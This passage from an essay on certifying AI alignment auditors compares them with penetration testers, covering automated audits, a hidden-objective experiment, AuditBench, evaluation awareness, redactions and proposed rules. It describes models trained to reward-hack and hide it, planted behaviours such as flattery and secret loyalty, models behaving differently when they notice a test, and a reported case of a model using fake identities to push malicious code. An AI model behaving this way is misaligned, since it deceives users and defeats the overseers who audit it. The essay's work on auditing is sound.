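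3. It reviewed the model's behaviour in training, looking for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at the task.
4. It ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour in simulated situations.
5. It had Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, and other outside organisations run their own tests.
6. It investigated particular worries, such as destructive actions and dishonesty.

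The automated audit is the closest equivalent of a penetration test. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the method, an investigator model probes the target in 2,300 sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios written by people. The investigator can write the target's instructions, play the user and invent the results of any tools the target tries to use. It can also write the opening words of the target's answer, or rewind a conversation and try something else. A penetration tester can't do either with a client's server. A separate judge model then scores the target on about 30 dimensions, including honesty.

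A tendency that appears in one session in 10,000 has about a 21% chance of appearing in the audit's 2,300 sessions, yet a model that holds a million conversations a day would show it about 100 times a day. The audit should be more likely to catch tendencies that its scenarios provoke, since their writers targeted awkward cases, but it has no such advantage with a tendency that nobody thought of.

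Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model yet, but also that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. *Section 4a*, a summary of the chapter that reports both conclusions, explains that a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Penetration testers reason similarly when they rate a flaw in a payments system as more serious than the same flaw in a system where an attacker could do less damage.

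In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5.1, had done slightly worse than Opus 5 on the automated audit, and raised its estimate of alignment risk from very low to low. Another of its 2026 system cards included Claude's own review of the alignment assessment, a practice with no counterpart in penetration testing.

An outside assessment of an AI company can take much longer than a penetration test. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so it isn't an alignment audit, but it is the best recent example of outsiders working inside a leading AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models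 About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. That comes to about 140 working days in total, compared with 5 to 20 for a typical penetration test.

### Teams searching for a planted aim

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows in advance what there is to find, so nobody can count what the auditors missed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a model a hidden objective and asking other teams to find it.

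*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. If the reward model gave higher scores to answers containing a recipe, for example, the language model would include recipes whether or not the user wanted one. The team also trained the language model not to reveal what it was doing.

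Other teams then audited the model without knowing its aim. They tested its behaviour, searched its training data and used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Several teams identified both the aim and the particular biases. Their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the one team without access to it failed.

One failure is weak evidence, because that team could also have been less skilled or less lucky. But the explanation is plausible. Training data is to a model roughly what source code is to a website. Someone who can read the training data may find the cause of a problem without first provoking the symptom. CHECK firms get a network plan from the customer for a similar reason.

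Like all exams with planted flaws, the experiment also had the defect that its flaw was chosen deliberately. A developer who hides an aim picks one that can be described neatly, whereas a tendency that arises by accident may be vaguer and may not be a single aim.

### Automated auditors and 56 models

Later work has used AI agents instead of human teams and dozens of models instead of one. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

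The researchers made four versions of each, 56 models in all. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train every model not to disclose the behaviour.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the target and use one extra set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, or about 19,000 words, it had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, almost 900 runs per set, so luck matters much less than it did in the university study.

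| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Records of conversations run by Petri, a ready-made auditing program | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the target's answers, with a helper model supplying many variations | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with the same help | 58.0% |
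| Adjusting the target's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three techniques in the middle of the table did no better than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues found three main reasons good tools failed to help the agent: it used them too little, could not separate signal from noise, or saw the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis from it. ARTEMIS had much the same trouble on the university network.

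The agent's findings also depended on its tools. With Petri's conversations, it identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

The success rates overstate the agent's ability because they don't account for false findings. A penetration tester who reported ten weaknesses, nine of which didn't exist, would soon lose clients. Every model also had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew there was one to find, so the rates don't show how often it would report a problem in a sound model. CREST's sample questions don't show how often a candidate would report a weakness in a sound system either.

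The score depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour, which is the most awkward result for anyone hoping to set an exam. The best technique found the behaviour in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned it from documents. On models that had learned it from conversations, the technique helped only modestly, and that benefit largely disappeared under the stronger training against confession. An examiner could make the exam easy or hard by choosing the method of planting, and nobody knows which method best imitates a tendency that a model picks up by accident.

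### Six features that matter for certification

A certificate is useful only if examiners can set fair tasks, agree on the answers and compare candidates. The table lists the features of penetration testing that make this possible.

| Feature | Penetration testing | Alignment auditing | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search | Open-ended; examiners can plant flaws | Open-ended; researchers can plant tendencies | Holds |
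| Proof | A working attack | An inference from behaviour | Weakens |
| Shared records | Public catalogue and severity scale | Each developer's own scales | Weakens |
| The target | A server behaves the same in a test | A model may notice the test | Fails |
| Number of targets | Millions of systems | A few leading models | Weakens |
| Number of auditors | Hundreds of competing firms | A handful | Fails for now |

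### What counts as proof?

When a tester takes over a server, the client's staff can repeat the steps and see the result. An auditor can offer the record of a conversation. Bot Mutiny, for example, relays an account from Anthropic that, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The record shows what the model did, but it is harder to settle whether it would do something similar in another setting, and why.

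An exploit shows that a weakness exists, which is usually all the client needs to fix it. An alignment finding describes how often a model does something and under what conditions. The most worrying findings also concern what the model is trying to achieve, which nobody observes directly.

Competent people can disagree about the same evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the next edition. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both sides had seen the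 non-public data, and the disagreement was about the speed of research, which ought to be easier to measure than a tendency to deceive.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the company that misalignment risk is low. But he calls judgements about whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold "a function of vibes", since the company gathers a lot of data and then decides.

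Penetration testing is less clear-cut than it looks. The ten professionals on the university network often disagreed with the researchers about how severe a valid finding was. An alignment auditor can also make a finding nearly as checkable as an exploit by running the same scenario many times. If a model misleads the user in 30 runs out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 21% and 39%, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

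This reply works for findings about behaviour, which an examiner could mark fairly, but not for claims about a system's aims. In the experiments, examiners could mark those claims only because they had planted the aim themselves.

### Catalogues and severity scores

Penetration testers share the CVE catalogue of known flaws and the CVSS severity scale. Examiners rely on both, partly because "known vulnerabilities" would otherwise be hard to define.

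Alignment auditors have partial lists of behaviours, such as the 14 in AuditBench or the 30 or so dimensions in Anthropic's audit, but no shared record of which tendencies have been found in which models and how severe they were. Developers mostly compare a model with their own earlier ones. Anthropic, for example, called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Readers can't tell from that ranking how any of these models compares with a rival's.

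Outsiders can at least compare companies' system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, but does not test the models.

The lack of a shared catalogue of flaws and a severity scale is probably the easiest gap to close. Software security had to build its CVE catalogue too, and a 2018 study by Allodi and colleagues found that even security professionals make many mistakes with CVSS, so a severity scale can be useful without being precise. Petri is publicly available, and Anthropic used it for external comparisons in the Mythos Preview card.

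A catalogue of alignment findings would go out of date faster than a catalogue of software flaws. A software flaw stays the same until someone patches it, so its entry is useful to everyone who runs that version. A model's tendency may change with the next round of training, and Anthropic alone released several models in 2026. The catalogue might still show which kinds of tendency keep coming back.

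### A target that may recognise the test

Unlike a server, which responds to a penetration tester's request as it would to anyone else's, a language model may respond differently to an auditor than to an ordinary user because some of the auditor's messages look like a test.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the company's figures for several models. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of six or more out of ten meant that the investigator could connect this awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached six or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

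cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. Both matter. Suppose a model misleads users in 10% of situations like those in the audit, but never when it notices a test, and it notices 43% of the time. The audit will then report a rate of 5.7%. Auditors who knew all this could correct for it. But if the model notices mostly in the situations where it would otherwise mislead someone, the reported rate could be close to zero, with nothing in it to correct. Awareness could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nobody real will get hurt.

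Penetration testing has a milder version of the problem when the client's staff know about the test, as they did at the university. Clients deal with this by ordering a covert red team exercise. Developers can do something similar by monitoring pilot use, where the model does real work for real people. They can also look inside the model for signs of suspicion, which is how Anthropic got its 43%, whereas clients can't examine their staff in this way.

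An alignment audit is harder to hide from its target than a penetration test. A client can keep a penetration test secret from its staff without changing the test, but an auditor has to show the model the scenario itself, and more capable models are likely to get better at spotting signs that it is a test. An exam for auditors would therefore have to include models that behave well when they notice they are being tested, a problem CREST has never had in certifying penetration testers.

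### Few models and few auditors

A busy penetration tester might work on 25 networks a year. Between 28 October 2025 and 5 November 2026, METR published nine reviews and evaluations of particular companies' models, risk reports or monitoring systems, seven concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. Even a leading outside auditor therefore sees few cases, mostly from one company.

That makes it hard to judge auditors by their record. A study of whether an exam predicts auditors' performance would need about 85 people, probably a large share of everyone who does this work outside the AI companies. It would also need real findings to compare them on, and there are few.

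Researchers can build models for alignment auditors to practice on. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of their models, which are based on Llama 3.3, and a second set based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. That is more practice than most junior penetration testers get before their first exam. But practice on these models may not prepare auditors for current ones, because Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and a model of its size is a much simpler target than Mythos 5.2. A penetration tester who has learned on a small network can at least expect a large one to run some of the same software.

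There are also few alignment auditors. CREST accredits over 500 firms, while the same names recur in alignment audits: METR, AISI, Andon Labs and Redwood Research, whose employee worked with METR's to probe OpenAI's monitoring systems. METR lists five companies it has piloted risk assessments with: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

A certificate is less useful to an AI company choosing among four or five auditing organisations than to a council choosing among hundreds of penetration testing firms, because the company can read the organisations' past work and talk to their staff. People outside the company who have to decide how much to trust the result can't do this.

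A small field also changes the incentives. The pollution experiment in Gujarat showed how badly auditors can behave when the plants they audit choose and pay them. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and tokens (the units in which developers meter model use). Its income comes from donations, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million. But the companies still decide whether to invite it back, and METR has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team at Anthropic had turned down a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

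The best argument for patience is that AI auditing is a young field. METR became an independent organisation only in 2023, and CREST took more than a decade to grow to its present size. If outside audits become routine, more firms will probably start offering them, and buyers will then face the problem that certificates were designed to solve.

### What the auditor may see and publish

The November assessment of Anthropic is the clearest case in which access determined what an audit could find. METR wanted to know whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

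Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR was allowed to read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

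Even a highly skilled outsider could not have reached that conclusion from the public version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar point about the benchmark scores. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump, but the scores of unreleased models ruled that out. METR's staff had not expected so much acceleration before they saw the internal data.

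METR's access was also limited, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. In an earlier exercise, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, four companies let METR test internal models, with access to their written reasoning.

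Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, and many people worried about AI might share it. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state where they depended on missing evidence and list the kinds of data it could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

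The redactions did not make METR's analysis worse, but they meant that readers, like the council with a clean report, had to trust work they couldn't see. Secrecy is normal in penetration testing too, but there the client gets the tester's full report and is usually the one with the most to lose. In an AI audit, the company already knows its own data, and everyone else needs the auditor's opinion.

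CHECK partly addresses the problem of withheld findings, since NCSC can see the testing firm's full report. No government body had an equivalent right to see METR's unredacted findings, so Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena those findings.

More access does not always make an audit better, and a skilled auditor who can only send a model text may do better than a weak one with full access. METR (2026) had Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report for its March review, but the quality of that review still depended on the reviewers. In AuditBench, tools that examined a model's internals did worse on average than the best methods that only sent it text. The internals tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit and made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations.

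The kind of access seems to matter more than the amount. Marks and colleagues' teams needed samples of the training data, and the agents in AuditBench got little from the model's internals. The two experiments used different models and very different auditors, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But a company that lets outsiders examine its model's internals while withholding its training data may be giving them less useful access than it appears to.

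## What would a scheme for alignment auditors need?

A scheme for alignment auditors could start with rules on conduct, such as who may pay an auditor, how to protect a company's secrets and who receives the full report. British penetration testing schemes have had rules like these for years, and such rules are useful even when nobody can tell a good auditor from a mediocre one. Certifying the skill of individual auditors should wait, because nobody has yet shown that a certificate would identify those who find more problems. Lawmakers have begun to set conditions for outside evaluators, but so far they ask for expertise without saying how to measure it.

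### What governments already ask of evaluators

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers misaligned and deceptive models, a developer that signs must normally have independent evaluators test a model in addition to its own staff. The evaluators count as adequately qualified if they have:

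- significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate information security
- an agreement to protect confidential information, if they need access to it.

The code gives examples of suitable backgrounds for evaluation teams: a PhD or recognised publications, having designed a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. It doesn't require an exam. In a new field, work in another field with directly transferable knowledge is enough, so an experienced penetration tester could probably qualify for some of these jobs. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, compared with 5 to 10 days for a typical penetration test.

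The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these conditions. It can also go without an evaluator if the new model is much like an earlier one that it has judged safe, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. After a failed search (the code's example is a public call open for 20 business days), the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. If "adequately qualified" came to mean "certified" and only a dozen people held the certificate, more searches would fail, and more models could reach the market without an outside test.

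California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting "covered" audits from that date. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so an alignment audit that no state law requires would probably fall outside it.

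According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must give the state specified information, avoid conflicts of interest and show their registration number in advertisements. The summary mentions no exam or minimum experience. A buyer could easily mistake the registration number for a sign of skill.

The second law, Senate Bill 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations". The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says the state will set requirements for these organizations' expertise, methods and independence. BSA, a software industry association that criticised the bill, pointed out that developers don't have to use one.

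Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing for auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills, describes both measures in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's governor asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether to embed evaluators inside AI companies and set standards for an adequate audit, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

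### Two proposals for accrediting auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It recommends a programme that certifies individuals in tiers, starting with basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialties such as alignment or biosecurity. The programme could also accredit organisations, based on their certified staff and quality management. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors, would sit above the programme, with power to inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out AI audits or might do so, which gives them both experience and a commercial interest.

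The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) puts more weight on who chooses the auditor. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits. This resembles the system in the Gujarat pollution experiment, which cut false passes by 80%. But the fee would be opt-in, so a developer that wanted a lenient auditor could presumably stay out.

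| Rule or proposal | What it asks of an evaluator | Who decides whether an evaluator qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Expertise, experience, security, confidentiality | The developer |
| California AB 1405 | Registration, independence, a signed report | A state agency, through registration |
| California SB 813 | Expertise, credible methods, independence | A state agency, under requirements still to come |
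| Brundage and colleagues | Tiered certificates and specialist endorsements | An accreditation programme under an oversight board |
| Federation of American Scientists | Accreditation against minimum standards | A federal clearinghouse |

### Certify people, accredit firms, or both?

The British record supports accrediting organisations first. An accreditor can check an organisation's security, insurance, staff vetting and complaints procedure before the organisation works on a client's system, and those checks do not depend on measuring skill.

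The record also supports making one named person responsible for each job, as CHECK does with its Primary Team Leader. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings.

Whether that person also needs a certificate is a matter of judgement for now. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, an organisation's accreditation would rest partly on its certified staff, so it would be weak evidence of skill until someone had tested whether the certificates measure skill. The proposal would let people without accreditation take part in limited roles, which would help this small field avoid shutting out useful researchers.

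A CHECK-style ban on working for more than one firm would be harder to justify, because some subjects probably have too few specialists for each auditing organisation to employ its own. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to subcontract such work.

### Exam, track record or references?

None of the three is strong enough to use alone. Practical exams probably predict job performance only modestly. Published discoveries correlated better than the OSCP did with scores on the university network, but among only ten testers. Auditors choose which clients provide their references.

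An auditor's track record is also harder to inspect in AI auditing, because much of the best work is confidential. An overseer who could read full audit reports would have better evidence than a hiring committee reading published ones. A random sample of reports would be better than the two that firms choose when they apply to CHECK.

A scheme could reasonably start with a review of past reports and a short practical exam that only screens out people who can't do the basic work. The designer would have to set the pass mark by judgement, and a low one would be safer while the exam's value is unknown.

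### Who should run the scheme, and who must use it?

The CREST exam leak showed the weakness of a body whose members elect the people who judge them. Practitioners still have to write the exams, since few other people could. But someone outside the trade should see the evidence in a disciplinary case and decide the penalty. Brundage and colleagues suggest a board with significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, several sources of funding, and members whom more than one government can appoint or remove.

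It is less clear whether a government agency or a non-profit should run the scheme. NCSC has the technical staff to read penetration testing reports, but not every government has an equivalent for AI. Brundage and colleagues prefer a private non-profit whose standards the government approves, partly because it could pay more than the civil service. However, a non-profit would depend on its funders, as CREST does.

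In Britain, demand for approved testers came mainly from large buyers and from shared networks that required their use as a condition of joining, without a general licensing law. Governments could create similar demand for AI auditors by buying AI services for health or defence only from companies that have passed an audit by an approved organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, though they note that some leading developers sell little to governments.

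A law like Illinois's covers those companies too. But mandatory audits give a developer that only wants to pass more reason to look for a lenient auditor, so a mandate needs rules on who chooses and pays the auditor.

### How long should an approval last?

CREST's certificates last three years, and CREST took about a decade to add containers to its syllabus. NCSC reviews its CHECK standard every year. The experts who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter wanted a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. An annual review looks safer for AI, since Anthropic alone released several major models in 2026, but rewriting the rules too often would leave auditors little time to learn them.

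An auditor's accreditation and the results of its audits should expire on different schedules. Brundage and colleagues propose that each result list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and lapse when those conditions change materially. A new model version might therefore need a fresh audit within weeks, while the auditor's accreditation could run for a year or more. There is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

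### Rules that could start now

These rules have precedents in penetration testing, and a scheme could adopt them without first deciding which auditing methods are best.

| Rule | Precedent | What an AI version has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | CHECK reports must not favour any vendor's products | Shares in AI companies, job moves, dependence on one client |
| Handling secrets | CHECK firms may take away only the sensitive data the report needs, and must later erase test data or store it securely | Model weights, training data, unreleased capabilities |
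| Reporting standard | CHECK reports state the scope, restrictions and evidence | Refused access, number of test runs, signs that the model noticed the test |
| Copies to an overseer | NCSC's contractual right to see reports | Who receives them, and how to protect them |
| Complaints and removal | CREST's complaints process | Complaints from employees and the public as well as the client |

Conflicts of interest will be the hardest to regulate, because so many experts have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, and from having any interest that would impair their independence. Brundage and colleagues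 want cooling-off periods in both directions, but would let recent employees of an AI company do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in it.

Alignment auditors would also find it hard to avoid depending on one client. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client starts to threaten an auditor's independence when it provides about 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% from each, and it would need seven to stay below 15%. With so few leading developers, a commercial auditor could meet that limit only by taking on other work, so paying auditors from a central fund looks more practical.

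The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed, according to Johnson, by more than 200 researchers and evaluators, would let companies redact reports only for a limited time and for reasons that include intellectual property, security and public safety. Anthropic's reason for its November redactions, that the material could speed up other developers, would probably qualify. The rule would therefore have let the company delay publishing the evidence but required it to do so eventually.

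The letter also asks for the same access as highly privileged employees, direct communication with the company's board, and funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. These conditions go well beyond what a CHECK tester gets, but they make sense because an embedded evaluator has to investigate the company's conduct as well as its model.

An overseer with full copies of audit reports could check whether the redacted versions were fair, but the collection would attract spies. The NCSC leaves its most sensitive reports with the customer and reads them on request, and an AI overseer could do the same. Developers could agree to this arrangement by contract without waiting for a law.

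Auditors also need protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) warns in its review of earlier research that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, so it treats legal protection as one factor in who can audit at all. Penetration testers get this protection from signed permission. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" for good-faith testing if the auditor follows established practice and discloses findings responsibly.

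### One better auditor or several?

A company or regulator with a fixed budget may do better to pay for a second auditor than to look for a more qualified one. Suppose a model has one hidden problem and an ordinary auditor has a 0.3 chance of finding it. If two such auditors work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. With five, it is 0.83. A more qualified auditor working alone might have a 0.4 chance.

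A certificate would probably not deliver even that improvement. Suppose half of all auditors are strong, with a 0.4 chance, and the rest are weak, with a 0.2 chance. If the certificate correlates with skill at 0.3, about 60% of its holders are strong, and a holder's average chance is 0.32. Hiring a second auditor at random raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.51. The second audit costs about as much as the first, but checking a certificate costs almost nothing, so a buyer can do both.

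The 0.51 figure assumes that the second auditor's chance of finding the problem is still 0.3 after the first has failed. Often it will be lower, because the first auditor's failure is some evidence that the usual tools don't reveal the problem. Suppose all auditors use the same tools, which can reveal half of all problems, and each auditor finds 60% of those and none of the others. The first auditor's chance of finding a given problem is still 0.3, but if the first misses it, the second's chance is about 0.17.

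| Auditors | Chance that at least one finds the problem, if independent | Chance if they share tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |

In this example, two auditors with unrelated methods do slightly better than five who all use the same methods. No number of auditors using those same methods can get past 50%.

Something similar happened on the university network, where all ten professionals missed a way into the old management controller that an AI agent found with a different tool. Shared training can also lead auditors to miss the same flaws, since people who took the same course tend to look in the same places. A popular certificate might make this worse by giving every candidate the same syllabus. If it raised each auditor's chance of finding a given flaw from 0.3 to 0.4 but taught them all the same methods, five certified auditors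 could still find fewer flaws than five uncertified ones who worked differently.

A scheme can encourage independence by having auditors finish their own investigations before they compare notes, and by giving them different starting points, such as the training data for one and conversations for another. The open letter calls for companies to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. But each additional auditor is another possible source of leaks and false findings. If every auditor has a 10% chance of reporting a problem that isn't there, five have a 41% chance of producing at least one such report, which someone then has to check.

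### How a scheme could test itself

A scheme for alignment auditors could test its own certificates with planted flaws, as the BuggyCart experiment tested scanning companies. It would take four steps:

1. Train new models with hidden tendencies, using several methods of planting, and include some models with nothing hidden.
2. Recruit certified auditors, people who failed the exam and people who never took it, and give them all the same time and access.
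3. Have markers who don't know who is certified count the correct findings and the false ones.
4. Record the results by credential, and let an outside body publish the correlation with its margin of error, whatever it turns out to be.

The models must be new each time. The CREST leak showed how quickly knowledge of reused targets spreads among colleagues, and the AI tools that auditors use could also learn about old targets from their training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding "canary" data, distinctive text that later reveals whether a developer trained a model on the test material. They also recommend committing to the questions and measures before anyone sees the results, which would make it harder for a certifying body to drop an embarrassing study or switch to a flattering measure.

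The main obstacle is the number of auditors. The table shows the range that would typically surround a measured correlation of 0.3.

| Auditors tested | 95% range for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 to 0.78 |
| 30 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| 85 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| 350 | 0.20 to 0.39 |

With 30 auditors, the result would be consistent with either a useless certificate or an unusually good one. A study of that size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual significance level. It could rule out a near-perfect certificate and might reveal a very bad one, but it couldn't justify calling the certificate proof of skill.

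Even 85 auditors may not be enough, because luck strongly affects the result of each audit. Scanners could in principle detect 29 of BuggyCart's flaws, so one scan gave 29 results, each a hit or a miss. An alignment target often has a single hidden tendency, so an audit gives only one result. In the earlier example, strong auditors have a 0.4 chance of finding it, weak auditors have a 0.2 chance, and the certificate correlates with skill at 0.3. If each auditor tries one target, the correlation between certificate and result shrinks to about 0.07, and researchers would need about 1,800 auditors to detect it. With 20 targets each, the correlation is about 0.21, and detecting it would still take about 170 auditors.

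Researchers could make each audit more informative by planting several separate tendencies in one model, as long as these don't interfere with one another, or by giving partial credit for useful evidence. Repeating the study every year with the same 30 people would reduce the effect of luck but leave the sample at 30. Schemes in several countries could pool their results if they used the same targets.

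A small scheme could still publish useful figures, such as how many planted tendencies its auditors found in total, how many they reported in clean models, and how often two auditors given the same evidence reached the same conclusion. Brundage and colleagues list agreement between auditors among their measures of audit quality, but it is only a partial measure because two auditors with the same blind spot will agree. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that a second auditor with equal access repeat selected audits, much as engineers repeated a fifth of the pollution readings in Gujarat.

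### Would certifying now fix immature methods in place?

Critics of early certification argue that nobody yet knows what good auditing looks like, so a scheme would turn current habits into requirements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend. When California considered its registry, the state's Chamber of Commerce called it premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors' quality. Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber predicted the registry "will breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but it could still be right about the missing standards.

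AuditBench illustrates the danger. A scheme might well have required auditors to use Petri or to look inside the model, and either rule would have taken time away from methods that worked better. Once a syllabus, courses and a few hundred certificate holders depend on a method, many people have a reason to keep it.

Brundage and colleagues accept that standards should not "lock in immature practices", so they propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting auditors choose their methods. CHECK shows that this is at least possible, since NCSC first told testers to use automatic tools and later only allowed them to. But broad goals also give auditors room to cut corners, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that loose standards invite companies to shop for a favourable opinion.

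Delaying a scheme has risks too. Illinois already requires annual audits, and the EU code already calls for developers to judge who is qualified. Without a scheme, those judgements will rest largely on reputation and the developer's preference. Supporters of the California registry made a similar argument, and the head of the Transparency Coalition called the registry "a good first step". But a bad scheme could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", for example if a company could point to a weak audit after its model caused harm.

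The objection applies most strongly to a personal certificate with a fixed syllabus, and hardly at all to rules on payment, confidentiality, reports and complaints, which will remain useful even if auditors replace every tool they now use. An exam could run alongside these rules as a trial, with passes that expire quickly, new targets and a plain statement that the link between exam results and real performance is unknown. The scheme should present a pass as evidence of skill only once its published range for that correlation is clearly above zero.
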